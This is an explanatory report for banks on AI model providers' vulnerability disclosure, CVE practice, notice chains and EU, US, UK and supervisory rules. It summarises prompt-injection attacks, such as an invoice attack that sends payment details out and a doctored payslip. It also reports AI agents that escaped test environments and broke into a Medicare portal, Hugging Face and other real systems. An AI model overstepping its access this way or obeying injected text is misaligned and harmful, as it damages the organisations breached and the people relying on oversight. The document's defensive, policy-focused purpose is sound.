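Deciding which model flaws count as vulnerabilities is also harder. Under the CVE rules, getting past an "inherently imperfect" detection technique generally isn't a vulnerability, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. A new phrasing that gets past a prompt injection filter probably falls under this exclusion. A flaw that lets the same injection steal a customer's files is much more likely to qualify for a CVE number, because the rules define a vulnerability by its effect on security. They also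 forbid a numbering authority to refuse a number solely because the technology is AI or a cloud service.

It can also be hard to decide how many CVEs to assign. If the hidden-text attack works on three companies' models that share no code, each model should get its own CVE. But when 50 software products all use one of those models, the count depends on whether there is a secure way to use it. If there is, each product that uses the model insecurely gets its own CVE; otherwise, one CVE covers them all. A software company could limit what the model can do, which looks like a secure way to use it, but prompt injection could still distort the model's answers, so reasonable people could arrive at either one CVE or 50.

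A flaw in an assistant that a bank builds for its own staff shouldn't get a CVE ID, because the CVE rules advise against assigning IDs to flaws in products that were never publicly available.

### What the large providers assign

Cloud companies used to publish very little about flaws they could fix themselves. A 2019 rule allowed a CVE for a cloud flaw if customers or others in the industry had to act, and Microsoft's *Anatomy of a Cloud-Service Security Update* (2022) described a practice consistent with that rule. The CVE programme's newer rules recommend a CVE for any flaw that could cause significant harm, even if nobody outside the supplier has to act. Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024) committed the company to assigning CVEs to critical flaws in its cloud services on that basis. Microsoft has since done so for a flaw in a hosted AI service, according to BeyondMachines'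 *Microsoft reports and patches vulnerabilities in Azure and AI services*. SecurityWeek's *Google Cloud to Assign CVEs to Critical Vulnerabilities* reported that Google Cloud made the same commitment for critical flaws in its products.

OpenAI's policy is much narrower. The company generally assigns CVEs to flaws in software it distributes, such as a program that customers install, but not to flaws on its own servers. Jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses are out of scope, and OpenAI asks people to report them through its safety channels, which don't lead to a CVE. The policy also covers only flaws discovered outside OpenAI's standard internal security processes, so the prompt injections that OpenAI's automated attacker found in Atlas probably wouldn't qualify, even if customers had been exposed to them for months.

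CVELogic's *openai CVE Vulnerabilities & CVE List* lists only two CVEs for OpenAI, one of them for Operator, a hosted agent. By late March 2026, OpenAI had rewarded reports of 409 vulnerabilities through its security bounty. Many were no doubt minor, but a bank that judged OpenAI's security by its CVE count would be badly misled.

The policy departs from the CVE Program's recommendation on harmful flaws, but the recommendation isn't binding. A finder who disagrees with a supplier's refusal to assign a CVE can publish the flaw and ask a Root to decide. MITRE, which assigns CVEs as a last resort, notes that such disputes are common when a company assigns them only to flaws above a certain level of risk. If the flaw is unpublished and the supplier denies that a vulnerability exists, the finder has to go through a formal dispute.

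Callahan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* that Anthropic became a CVE numbering authority on 28 July 2026, with a scope that includes its services as well as its software. Anthropic can therefore assign a CVE to a flaw in hosted Claude, though the designation doesn't commit it to doing so. Radical Notion's *Anthropic Vulnerabilities* counts 39 published CVEs for Anthropic's products, including one that attackers have exploited.

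Anthropic's new role also lets it decide first whether flaws in its own products get CVE numbers. In spring 2026, a security company confirmed three command injection flaws in Claude Code. According to flyingpenguin's *Anthropic All Thumbs in Attack on the Security Industry*, a blog post very hostile to Anthropic, Anthropic closed the report as informative, yet at least one of the flaws has a CVE. A finder in the same position today would have to ask Anthropic for the number first.

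### What a CVE scanner misses

Many banks look for vulnerabilities with scanners that compare the software on their machines with published CVEs. These scanners can find an old copy of Claude Code on a developer's laptop, but not a hosted model, because it isn't installed on the bank's machines. Even when a provider assigns a CVE to a hosted model, the record is tagged as covering a hosted-only service, and there is no version for the scanner to match.

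A bank can also filter these records out without meaning to. Microsoft added a column to its security guide that lets customers hide flaws requiring no action from them. Security teams have good reason to use it. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that the number of high- and critical-severity CVEs in June 2026 was more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Anthropic announced Mythos. But a team that hides the no-action records also hides most of the records about flaws in its hosted models.

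A scanner would probably miss all four of the earlier flaws in the bank's document assistant. Microsoft or Google might assign a CVE to the leak between clients if they rated it critical, but OpenAI probably wouldn't if the leak happened on its servers. The invoice attack might or might not get a CVE. No one would assign one to the jailbreak or the wrong interest rate. The bank therefore learns almost nothing about a hosted model from a clean scan, and someone has to read the provider's notices.

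### Where a notice stops

Notices about a flaw may go to someone other than the institution using the model. For example, a bank might buy a fraud-investigation tool from a software company, which rents the model behind it from a cloud company. When the model provider tells the cloud company about a flaw, the cloud company posts a message to its own customer, the software company. If an administrator there reads "no action required" and closes the message, the bank never hears about the flaw.

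Azure customers, for example, receive such messages in the Service Health section of their account, according to Microsoft's *Understanding Service Health communications for Azure vulnerabilities*. The bank in this example cannot see them because the account belongs to the software company. The software company may be reluctant to pass them on, since that could reveal which model it uses or make its product look unsafe. If each company passed on 80% of notices, a notice that had to go through three companies would reach the bank about half the time. If the bank's purchasing team then passed notices to the people who run the tool at the same rate, the notice would reach them 41% of the time.

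The CVE rules do more to inform a component's maker than its users. A supplier that is a numbering authority and learns of a flaw in a component it uses must notify the component's supplier, if that company is also an authority. The rules don't require it to contact the customers who bought the finished product. If someone writes an advisory for that product, it should cite the component's CVE so that a bank can link the product to the flaw.

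The CVE Program's *CVE Announce* (2026) describes a pilot meant to help with this. A flaw in a component doesn't always affect the products built on it, so the pilot looks at how suppliers could add to the CVE record whether their products are affected. The maker of the fraud tool could then state that its product was unaffected because it never lets the model open web addresses. But the pilot won't help with model flaws that never receive a CVE, because suppliers would have no record to add to. A bank is better off finding out which models its suppliers use and following the model providers' public notices itself.

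### When harm has already happened

A bank can send a vulnerability notice to the team that handles fixes, which will check whether the flaw is real and how urgent it is. But it has to send an incident notice at once to people who can preserve logs, find out what was taken and start the bank's own reports to its supervisors.

OpenAI's breach of an Australian government system shows what can happen when an incident first looks like a vulnerability. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a Medicare statistics portal. Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the agent accessed public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient-level records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed the events that followed, using emails and texts that the government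 tabled in parliament.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. On 10 September, at least 29 days later, it emailed the agency that runs the portal about a "security vulnerability". The email went to an address for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later in a daily check. They then spent several days confirming the vulnerability. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email and 92 days after it happened.

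The email explained that an OpenAI model had got into the server, so the agency had the essential facts from the start and bears some of the blame for the last nine days. But OpenAI's choice of address probably lengthened the delay. Under its policy for reporting flaws in other companies' software, OpenAI prefers to send private messages to security inboxes, which is sensible when nobody has exploited the bug. When the sender's own agent has already broken in, the sender should telephone someone senior and keep trying until they answer. *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) reports Anthony Albanese's complaint about how long OpenAI had taken.

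Anthropic told the affected organisations much sooner after discovering its own incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' real systems during security tests that were supposed to be sealed off from the internet.

| | OpenAI and the Medicare portal | Anthropic's three incidents |
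|---|---|---|
| Happened | 19 June | From April |
| Company identified it | By 12 August | 24 July |
| Told those affected | 10 September | 27 July |
| Became public | By 24 September | 30 July |

Anthropic took three days to send its notices, while OpenAI took at least 29. But Anthropic was no quicker to notice what its models had done, since the earliest incident went undetected for about three months. Two of the three affected organisations hadn't noticed either, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published its account. It didn't name any of them, which protected them from embarrassment and further attacks but made it hard for the third to recognise itself in the announcement.

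OpenAI's disclosure also helped organisations that were not involved in the breach. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic began its review two days later, and might otherwise have taken much longer to find its own incidents. *OpenAI models' Hugging Face breach is a red flag for bankers* (Crosman, 2026) presented the breach as a warning to those deploying agents. Banks took notice, and by November some in the US were tightening controls on their own agents, according to Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026).

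Published reports of incidents involving AI agents can help a bank decide how much freedom to give an agent, even if the bank doesn't use the product involved. These reports wouldn't appear in a list of CVEs, because a CVE identifies a weakness in a product rather than what an agent did. A bank that follows only a provider's security advisories could therefore miss them. For the same reason, a provider that has harmed a bank's systems shouldn't rely on the bank seeing a public post about it.

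## What the law requires of model providers

A provider can change or withdraw the promises in its disclosure policy at any time. Laws in the EU and California now impose binding duties as well, and a New York law follows on 1 January 2027. Most of these duties require the provider to report serious incidents to an authority. They rarely cover a researcher's report of a flaw that nobody has exploited, and few require the provider to tell its customers.

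### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU AI Act places its strictest duties for foundation models on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly the most capable models on the EU market. It presumes that a model belongs to this group if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations. The Act applies to providers anywhere in the world that place such a model on the EU market (see the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

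Under Article 55, these providers must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees such models. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, they must also keep "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection". Neither duty mentions a public reporting channel, a time limit for fixes or notice to customers. The Act defines a serious incident by its harm, such as a death, a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of fundamental rights, so a provider has no incident to report if a researcher discloses the hidden-text attack before anyone has used it.

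The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The EU's July 2026 amendment to the Act extended some deadlines, but according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the extra time is for high-risk AI systems. These include systems that score people's credit, so the delay matters more to banks than to model providers.

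A code of practice sets out in detail how providers can comply with the Act. Signing it is optional, because a provider can show compliance in other ways. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed in 2025, while Meta refused. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part of the code, along with a statement by the experts who led the drafting. They assumed that this part would apply to about 5 to 15 providers, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years.

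Signatories agree to send a first report within two days if their model led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The limit is 10 days for a death and 15 for serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights. They then send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. A leak of loan files through the provider's servers would probably fall under the five-day limit, which starts when the provider learns that its model was involved.

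The code also comes close to requiring a disclosure programme. It lists secure channels for outsiders to report security issues and, "as appropriate", bug bounties. But both are listed as measures against theft of the model and unauthorised access to it, and a signatory may substitute other measures that achieve the same aim. None of these measures apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. That exemption could cover the cheap models a bank might use to read invoices, although a provider is unlikely to refuse reports about them.

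The most demanding clause protects independent evaluators, to whom signatories must give free access for testing. Signatories may not take "any legal or technical retaliation" against evaluators for testing or publishing within the rules. Closing an evaluator's account would presumably count as technical retaliation, so this clause is broader than Anthropic's safe harbour, which mentions only legal action. Signatories must also have a public disclosure procedure that limits publication delays to 30 business days, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary.

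If this limit of 30 business days had applied to Radware's report of ZombieAgent, Radware could have published on 7 November 2025, 39 days before OpenAI fixed the flaw. But the limit would have applied only if Radware had been one of the evaluators that OpenAI selected to look for systemic risks. The code names four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A signatory could extend the same terms to everyone who reports a flaw, and a bank might reasonably ask a signatory why it hasn't done so.

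### The Cyber Resilience Act and online models

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) is the only law discussed here that requires a full disclosure programme. It applies to manufacturers of "products with digital elements" (hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network). From 11 December 2027, they must "put in place and enforce a policy on coordinated vulnerability disclosure". They must also give a contact address for reports, publish information about vulnerabilities they have fixed, and send out security updates with advice for users.

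Even this law sets no deadline in days for fixing a vulnerability. Manufacturers must be able to distribute updates that fix or mitigate vulnerabilities "in a timely manner", a phrase OpenAI also used in its 2024 bounty rules. They must also keep security updates separate from changes in function where technically feasible. Banks would welcome this for models because they could install a security fix without validating new behaviour, but a provider that retrains a model can hardly separate the fix from changes in behaviour.

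Many banks won't benefit, because the Act largely leaves out software that runs on someone else's computers. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* gives an example from the Commission's final guidance, published in July 2026, in which an app installed on a phone is a product but a web application reached only through a browser is not, unless it supports a product's functions. A bank that sends requests to a model through an API, or rents the model from a cloud company, is using this kind of remote service.

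The exception covers remote processing that a product needs in order to work, which counts as part of the product if the manufacturer designed it or someone else did so under the manufacturer's responsibility. On a plain reading, a model provider's phone app is therefore a product, and the model that answers the app's users is part of it. The same goes for a programming tool such as Claude Code, which runs on a developer's laptop but depends on a model elsewhere. The provider could therefore have duties towards a bank employee who uses its app but none covering the bank's lending assistant, even though the app and the assistant rely on the same model and have the same flaw.

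The Act is no simpler to apply when a bank uses a model through a software company's tool. A fraud tool that the company sells to run on the bank's machines is a product. If the tool calls another company's model over the internet, that model is probably not part of the product, because the Act excludes cloud services developed outside the manufacturer's responsibility. If the software company instead builds an open model into the tool, the model looks more like a component. The company would then have to handle the model's vulnerabilities and report them to whoever maintains it.

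If a bank downloads weights itself, there may be no manufacturer responsible for them under the Cyber Resilience Act. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), open-source software that its maker gives away generally doesn't count as being on the market, unless the maker uses it to earn money from other products or services. It is also debatable whether weights count as software, because the Act defines software as computer code and weights are numbers that code uses. The Commission's guidance isn't binding, and it leaves the overlap with the AI Act for possible later guidance.

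Under the part of the Cyber Resilience Act already in force, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents since 11 September 2026. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, they must send an early warning within 24 hours and more detail within 72 hours. The final report on an exploited vulnerability is due within two weeks after a fix or other corrective measure becomes available, and the final report on an incident is due within a month. The reports go to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) and to the EU agency ENISA. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* points out that the duty also covers products that were on the market before it began.

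The 24 hours run from when the manufacturer becomes aware of the exploitation. The Commission considers a manufacturer aware once an initial assessment has given it a reasonable degree of certainty. A provider that leaves a report unopened for two months might argue that it wasn't yet aware. The official reporting platform doesn't yet record when a manufacturer became aware of an exploited vulnerability, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), so the manufacturer has to show this from its own records.

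The manufacturer must also tell affected users about the vulnerability or incident and how they can protect themselves. If it doesn't do so in time, the CSIRT may tell them instead. Banks need this information, but the duty applies only after a vulnerability has been exploited or a severe incident has occurred. Radware demonstrated ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent, but there was no known attack on a customer, so neither report would have triggered the duty.

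Anyone may also report a vulnerability in a product to a CSIRT or ENISA. If attackers are already exploiting the vulnerability, the CSIRT must inform the manufacturer without undue delay. Banks could use this route, as could researchers whose emails to a provider go unanswered.

Banks may themselves be manufacturers under the Cyber Resilience Act. Noerr's *EU Commission sets out details of the Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that the Commission's guidance covers when banking apps count as products. A bank that puts an assistant in its phone app could have to report an attack on the app within 24 hours, and would then want the model provider to answer questions the same day.

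The Cyber Resilience Act leaves online services to another EU law, the NIS2 Directive, which covers medium-sized and larger cloud companies. NIS2 requires them to report significant incidents to national authorities and, where appropriate, to tell customers about incidents likely to disrupt the service. A company that sells access to a model through an API may well count as a cloud company, but that depends on how each country has written the directive into national law.

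### California, New York and the UK

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. This threshold is ten times the EU's, so a model can be covered in the EU but not in California. Developers that release a model above California's threshold must publish a way for people to contact them. People could use this to report a security flaw, but the law doesn't say what the developer must do with the report.

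California's SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition covers only deaths and injuries from stolen model weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. A model that leaked a bank's loan files would not meet this definition. The law sets no deadline for fixing a flaw and doesn't require developers to notify customers.

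New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Large developers will have to report a safety incident to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. The Act also creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises many banks and insurers. Placing the office there could help information about incidents reach bank supervisors, but the Act doesn't require the department to warn a developer's customers.

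Both state laws face some political risk. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

The UK has no comparable statute for model providers. Its government published a voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI in January 2025, and ETSI, a European standards body, has since turned it into a European standard, EN 304 223. Developers and organisations that deploy AI systems must publish a clear vulnerability disclosure policy if they claim to follow the standard, so a bank that makes this claim for its own assistant would need a policy too. Developers must also provide security updates where possible and notify the organisations that use their models of these updates.

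The standard covers online models, which makes it a better fit for banks than the Cyber Resilience Act. But it is voluntary and sets no response or fix times. Following it also does not create a presumption of compliance with the Act. In late July 2026 the EU had not yet listed any standard that would create one, according to cyberresilienceact.eu.

### Earlier promises to governments

Model providers promised to encourage outside reports well before these laws applied. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, told the White House that they would set up bounties, contests or prizes for reporting weaknesses, or add AI systems to their existing bounties. The promise covered "unsafe behaviors" as well as security flaws. In their Hiroshima code of conduct that October, the G7 countries encouraged developers to help outsiders find and report vulnerabilities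 after release. In May 2024, 16 companies at the Seoul AI summit promised to encourage outsiders to find and report "issues and vulnerabilities".

None of these documents set a response time or gave anyone a way to complain. The companies did start programmes, and on a generous reading OpenAI and Anthropic have kept their promise to the White House. Both pay for jailbreaks, though only through their private biology programmes, and the promise did not require bounties to be open to everyone.

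The White House promises were to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues. The EU's code of practice now covers those issues, at least in part, for its signatories, but no US federal law does. Since 2025, the OECD has published reports on how companies follow the Hiroshima code. These make the companies easier to compare, but the companies write the reports themselves.

In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) considered how governments should turn such promises into law. They examined nine safety practices, including a reporting structure for vulnerabilities, and recommended that lawmakers begin mostly with broad principles, oversee companies closely and add specific rules over time. Specific rules are easier to enforce, but they go out of date quickly, and regulators knew less than developers about which practices would work.

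The EU has roughly followed this path for incidents. The Act requires providers to report them "without undue delay", and the code sets the number of days. The EU hasn't done the same for reports of flaws in online models. The case for waiting is weaker for these reports, because software companies have received similar ones for decades. A lawmaker can require a reply within three business days without understanding how a model works, though a fixed deadline for retraining a model would be much harder to justify.

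### Why a bank may never hear about a report

| Law | Event | First report due | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code | Serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | EU AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Exploited vulnerability or severe incident in a product | 24 hours | National CSIRT and ENISA; affected users separately |
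| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Office of Emergency Services, or an authority such as the police |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Safety incident | 72 hours | The state |

A provider could meet its deadline for reporting a leak to the AI Office while the affected banks go on using its service. Suppose the provider's servers mix up two banks' sessions, and it reports the leak on day five. The AI Office must protect confidential information in the report, including trade secrets. It has no list of the provider's customers and no duty to warn them. The banks' own supervisors are separate bodies and may not see the report either.

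Secrecy is sometimes sensible, since details of an unfixed flaw can leak and providers might report less if an authority shared their reports widely. For this reason a CSIRT may, in exceptional circumstances, delay passing a report to its counterparts in other countries, such as during a coordinated disclosure. California exempts incident reports from its public records law. Starting in 2027, it will publish only yearly, anonymised summaries, which can't help a bank decide whether to switch off its assistant because they won't name the model.

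Data-protection law fills part of the gap. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company that processes personal data on a bank's behalf must tell the bank about a breach "without undue delay". This duty would cover the mixed-up sessions if they contained customers' details, but not a payslip designed to make a model double an applicant's income, because no personal data has leaked.

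The table below compares the parts of a good programme with these laws. The right-hand column includes voluntary codes because providers can choose not to sign them.

| Part of a programme | Required by law | Left to the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Public channel and disclosure policy | Cyber Resilience Act, for products, from 11 December 2027 | Most online models; the EU and UK codes ask for parts of this |
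| Jailbreaks and wrong answers in scope | No | Entirely |
| Safe harbour | No | Entirely, though EU code signatories must protect selected evaluators |
| Acknowledgment and triage times | No | Entirely |
| Time limit for a fix | Cyber Resilience Act, from 11 December 2027, but only "in a timely manner" | Any number of days |
| Limit on how long a finder must stay silent | No | Entirely, though the EU code sets 30 business days for selected evaluators |
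| Bug bounty | No | Entirely; the EU code and the 2023 promises encourage one |
| Report to an authority | AI Act, Cyber Resilience Act, NIS2 and SB 53; RAISE Act from January 2027 | Flaws that have caused no serious harm and that nobody has exploited |
| Notice to customers | Cyber Resilience Act, for exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents in products; NIS2, for some service incidents; GDPR, for personal data breaches | Everything else, including most flaws in online models |
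| Public advisory after a fix | Cyber Resilience Act, for products, from 11 December 2027 | Online models |
| CVE for a model flaw | No | Largely, within the CVE Program's own rules |

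## What financial supervisors expect of institutions

Few financial supervisors have the authority to tell model providers how to handle reports of flaws, but all of them can require banks to find out certain things about their suppliers. None of the main rules and guidance on AI suppliers requires a bank to choose a provider with a published disclosure programme. EU law comes closest by requiring banks to check whether their suppliers deal with vulnerabilities and report the critical ones. Other supervisors ask for due diligence, contract terms and monitoring, but do not spell out that a provider's disclosure policy matters to all three.

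| Text | Legal force | Does it name a supplier's disclosure programme? |
|---|---|---|
| Financial Stability Board's sound practices, 2026 | Voluntary | Implied |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) and its technical standards | Binding on institutions | Not by name, but institutions must check how suppliers handle and report vulnerabilities |
| UK outsourcing rules, with a 2021 supervisory statement | The rules bind institutions; the statement explains what the regulator expects | Implied |
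| UK critical third parties regime | Binding on the suppliers the Treasury designates | Implied by a duty to communicate with firms |
| UK Financial Conduct Authority's page on frontier AI, September 2026 | None | Implied by a question about suppliers and patches |
| US interagency guidance on third parties, 2023 | Not binding | Implied by due diligence on vulnerabilities |
| Singapore's proposed guidelines on AI risk, November 2025 | Not binding, though the supervisor considers how well institutions follow its guidelines | Implied by controls on third parties |

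### The Financial Stability Board's 12 practices

The FSB consulted on its practices in June 2026 and published the final report on 15 October. The practices are voluntary, and the June text, FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), calls them a menu and says they do not establish an international standard. According to DIGIT, the final report takes the same position. The law firm Skadden, in *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), still expects them to influence supervisors because they bring together what major regulators already ask for. A bank's own supervisor, which has formal powers over it, could therefore ask about the same practices.

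The final report keeps 12 practices on the same subjects as the draft. DIGIT reports that the FSB added material on agents, documentation, transparency and third-party risks. The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters story, describes a new recommendation that institutions set risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person for approval. The FSB also dropped a suggestion that institutions treat AI as "synthetic employees", and warned instead that agents may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. For the bank's document assistant, a sensible trigger would be any email that sends payment details to an address the bank doesn't know. That would catch the invoice attack even if the provider hadn't fixed the model.

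Practice 11 of the June text covers cyber risk. Under it, institutions give agents only the permissions they need, test models against attacks such as prompt injection, and install security patches "promptly but securely". A bank can't patch a hosted model, so the advice for when no patch is available is more useful. The FSB suggests virtual patching, in which a separate layer of software detects and blocks attempts to exploit a flaw. This works against the invoice attack if the layer checks where the assistant sends data, but it would help much less against the doctored payslip.

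The same practice encourages institutions to share information about AI incidents, near misses and threats through bodies such as the sector's information sharing and analysis centres. This way, a bank could learn about a model flaw from another bank, perhaps sooner than from the provider. But the other bank can share only what it has noticed or what a supplier has allowed it to repeat.

Practice 12 covers third-party suppliers of AI. The bank investigates a provider before choosing it, then signs a contract that gives the bank rights to information, access and audit, and sets terms for monitoring, continuity, data security and termination. Banks may share the cost of an audit, which is practical when hundreds of them use the same model. The June text doesn't mention disclosure programmes, though one would fit easily under due diligence or information rights.

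The omission is a little surprising because practice 12 discusses ways to make suppliers more transparent. It recommends model cards, which describe a model's data, uses and limits, and certificates such as ISO/IEC 42001, for which an outside auditor examines how a company manages AI. Both mostly describe conditions at the time of writing or audit, so a bank can't learn from a model card written in March about a flaw that a researcher finds in May. The FSB itself says that these tools are rarely tailored to finance and may not explain how to connect a model safely to a bank's systems.

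A case study in the June text comes closer to addressing vulnerability disclosure. It describes some large international banks that put notification clauses in their AI contracts, ask for notice of changes, and read vendors' release notes for new AI features that nobody at the bank has approved. Release notes are also worth reading for flaws, but a provider can fix a serious weakness and describe the new version only as more reliable. A bank that is notified of every change may still not know which ones fixed a vulnerability, or that it should search its logs for signs of exploitation.

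### Compensating controls, or no model at all

Practice 12 also says that a bank should add compensating controls if a provider won't supply enough information, though the FSB admits these are "sub-optimal". Its examples are extra testing before deployment, limiting the model to less important work at first, closer monitoring and stricter approval for certain actions.

Suppose the provider of the bank's document assistant refuses to say whether it would tell customers about a serious prompt injection flaw. The bank could require an employee to approve every email the assistant writes. If the assistant sends 400 a day and each check takes 30 seconds, the checks take three hours and 20 minutes, and the employee will probably stop reading carefully well before the end. The bank could instead require approval only for emails to addresses outside its records. If these make up 5% of the total,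 checking them takes ten minutes. This is quicker and arguably safer, provided that the list of known addresses is reliable.

Controls like these work even if no one warns the bank about a flaw, but the bank has to guess which flaws to prepare for. For example, it might guard the assistant's outgoing email and never learn that the provider's servers had been mixing up customers' sessions, which email controls can't catch.

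The FSB also says that a provider's warranties (contractual promises that something is true) and indemnities (promises to cover certain losses) can help make up for limited transparency. Both may improve the provider's incentives, and an indemnity might cover the cost of notifying customers after a leak, but the bank would still need another way to learn that a leak is happening.

If no control brings the risk within the level the bank has agreed to accept, the bank may decide not to use the model. The document is voluntary, and the word "may" makes this an option rather than an instruction even within it. Refusing the model is most realistic before the bank has built anything. A year later, when staff rely on the assistant and the old process is gone, the bank would have to find a replacement. Practice 12 is therefore to have exit plans where AI does important and risky work, using either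 another provider or a way to do the job by hand. Switching providers may not help, because the policies of the largest providers suggest that the next one would make equally vague promises about flaws.

The law firm Orrick (2026) notes that the FSB did not develop the 12 practices to address risks from frontier models, the most capable ones, though it thought some of the practices would help. A bank can still apply practice 12 to a frontier model it buys, but the practices are not the FSB's full answer to models that can find and exploit flaws on their own.

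### The EU makes banks ask

DORA has applied to banks, insurers, investment firms and most other financial institutions in the EU since 17 January 2025. It binds them directly, without national legislation. It has no special rules for foundation models, but it covers ICT services, meaning digital and data services supplied through computer systems on an ongoing basis. A model that a bank uses through an API almost certainly qualifies. Downloaded weights may not, because a developer that publishes them without support isn't obviously providing an ongoing service.

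The most relevant rule is Article 10 of the technical standards on ICT risk that the European Commission adopted in 2024. It requires an institution to verify whether its ICT suppliers handle vulnerabilities in the services they provide, and whether they report at least the critical ones to the institution in good time, along with statistics and trends. The institution must also ask suppliers to investigate relevant vulnerabilities, find the root causes and take suitable mitigating action. Smaller institutions under DORA's simplified regime have lighter duties.

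A public disclosure policy helps with only part of this check. Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies both describe how the company receives and assesses reports, which is decent evidence that it handles vulnerabilities, but neither commits the company to reporting critical ones to customers. A bank that files either policy as proof of compliance also needs a contract term requiring such reports, or at least a record of the notices it has received.

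Providers may also define vulnerabilities more narrowly than DORA does. DORA defines a vulnerability as a weakness or flaw in an asset, system, process or control that someone can exploit. The flaw that lets a payslip make a model double an applicant's income clearly fits this definition. A provider may nevertheless treat it as a content problem and leave it out of its vulnerability statistics, which would then look reassuring but be useless for this purpose. The model's misreading of an interest rate, which involves no attacker, is probably outside DORA's definition.

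Under DORA, every contract with an ICT supplier must require the supplier to help when an incident affects the service, either free or at a price fixed in advance. If the service supports a critical or important function, the supplier must also accept inspections and audits, and tell the institution about developments that could materially affect the supplier's ability to meet agreed service levels. This notice requirement may not cover flaws in the model. A model that leaks loan files can still answer every request on time, so a provider might argue that the leak didn't threaten its service levels.

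Each institution must keep a register of its contracts for ICT services. For critical or important functions, the register also covers the subcontractors that underpin the service, which could include the developer of the model inside a fraud-investigation tool. A bank can search the register when a model provider publishes an advisory, and supervisors can use it to see how many institutions depend on the same company, but the register does not notify anyone of a vulnerability.

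DORA doesn't specify what happens if a bank carries out its checks and the provider turns out to report nothing. The supervisor can criticise the bank for accepting the risk or for omissions in the contract, but the provider hasn't breached any duty to the supervisor unless the EU has designated it as critical.

### UK rules and statements

In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers, published a supervisory statement in March 2021 on how it expects firms to meet binding rules on outsourcing and risk. For important outsourcing, the PRA expects the contract to give the firm access, audit and information rights, and to require the supplier to report developments that could seriously affect the service. It also expects firms to monitor the supplier's subcontractors. These expectations imply an interest in how a model provider deals with flaws, but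 the statement does not mention disclosure programmes.

UK institutions now rely on outside AI for much of their most important work. A survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) found third-party AI in 53% of high-materiality systems (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). The 2024 survey's figure of 33% was a share of all AI uses, so the two figures don't show a 20-point rise.

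On 2 September 2026 the FCA published observations about frontier AI and cyber resilience. The legal blog Regulation Tomorrow stresses that they introduced no new rules, guidance or expectations. They do include a good question, which is whether firms have asked their key suppliers how those suppliers are preparing for AI-enabled vulnerability discovery and a larger number of patches. The FCA seems to have had ordinary software in mind. If a firm asked a model provider the same question, the two would soon be discussing the provider's disclosure programme, because a provider overwhelmed by machine-written reports will be slower to find the ones that describe real vulnerabilities.

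The FCA also asks firms whether they could carry out urgent repairs without creating new operational problems, and whether they can see which suppliers support their important services. It reports that models can combine several low-rated flaws into one serious attack. A bank should therefore be wary of a provider that promises to tell customers only about flaws it rates critical. For example, a modest flaw in the model and another in the bank's document search might together expose a client's files, and only the bank would know about the second.

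### US guidance leaves a gap around generative AI

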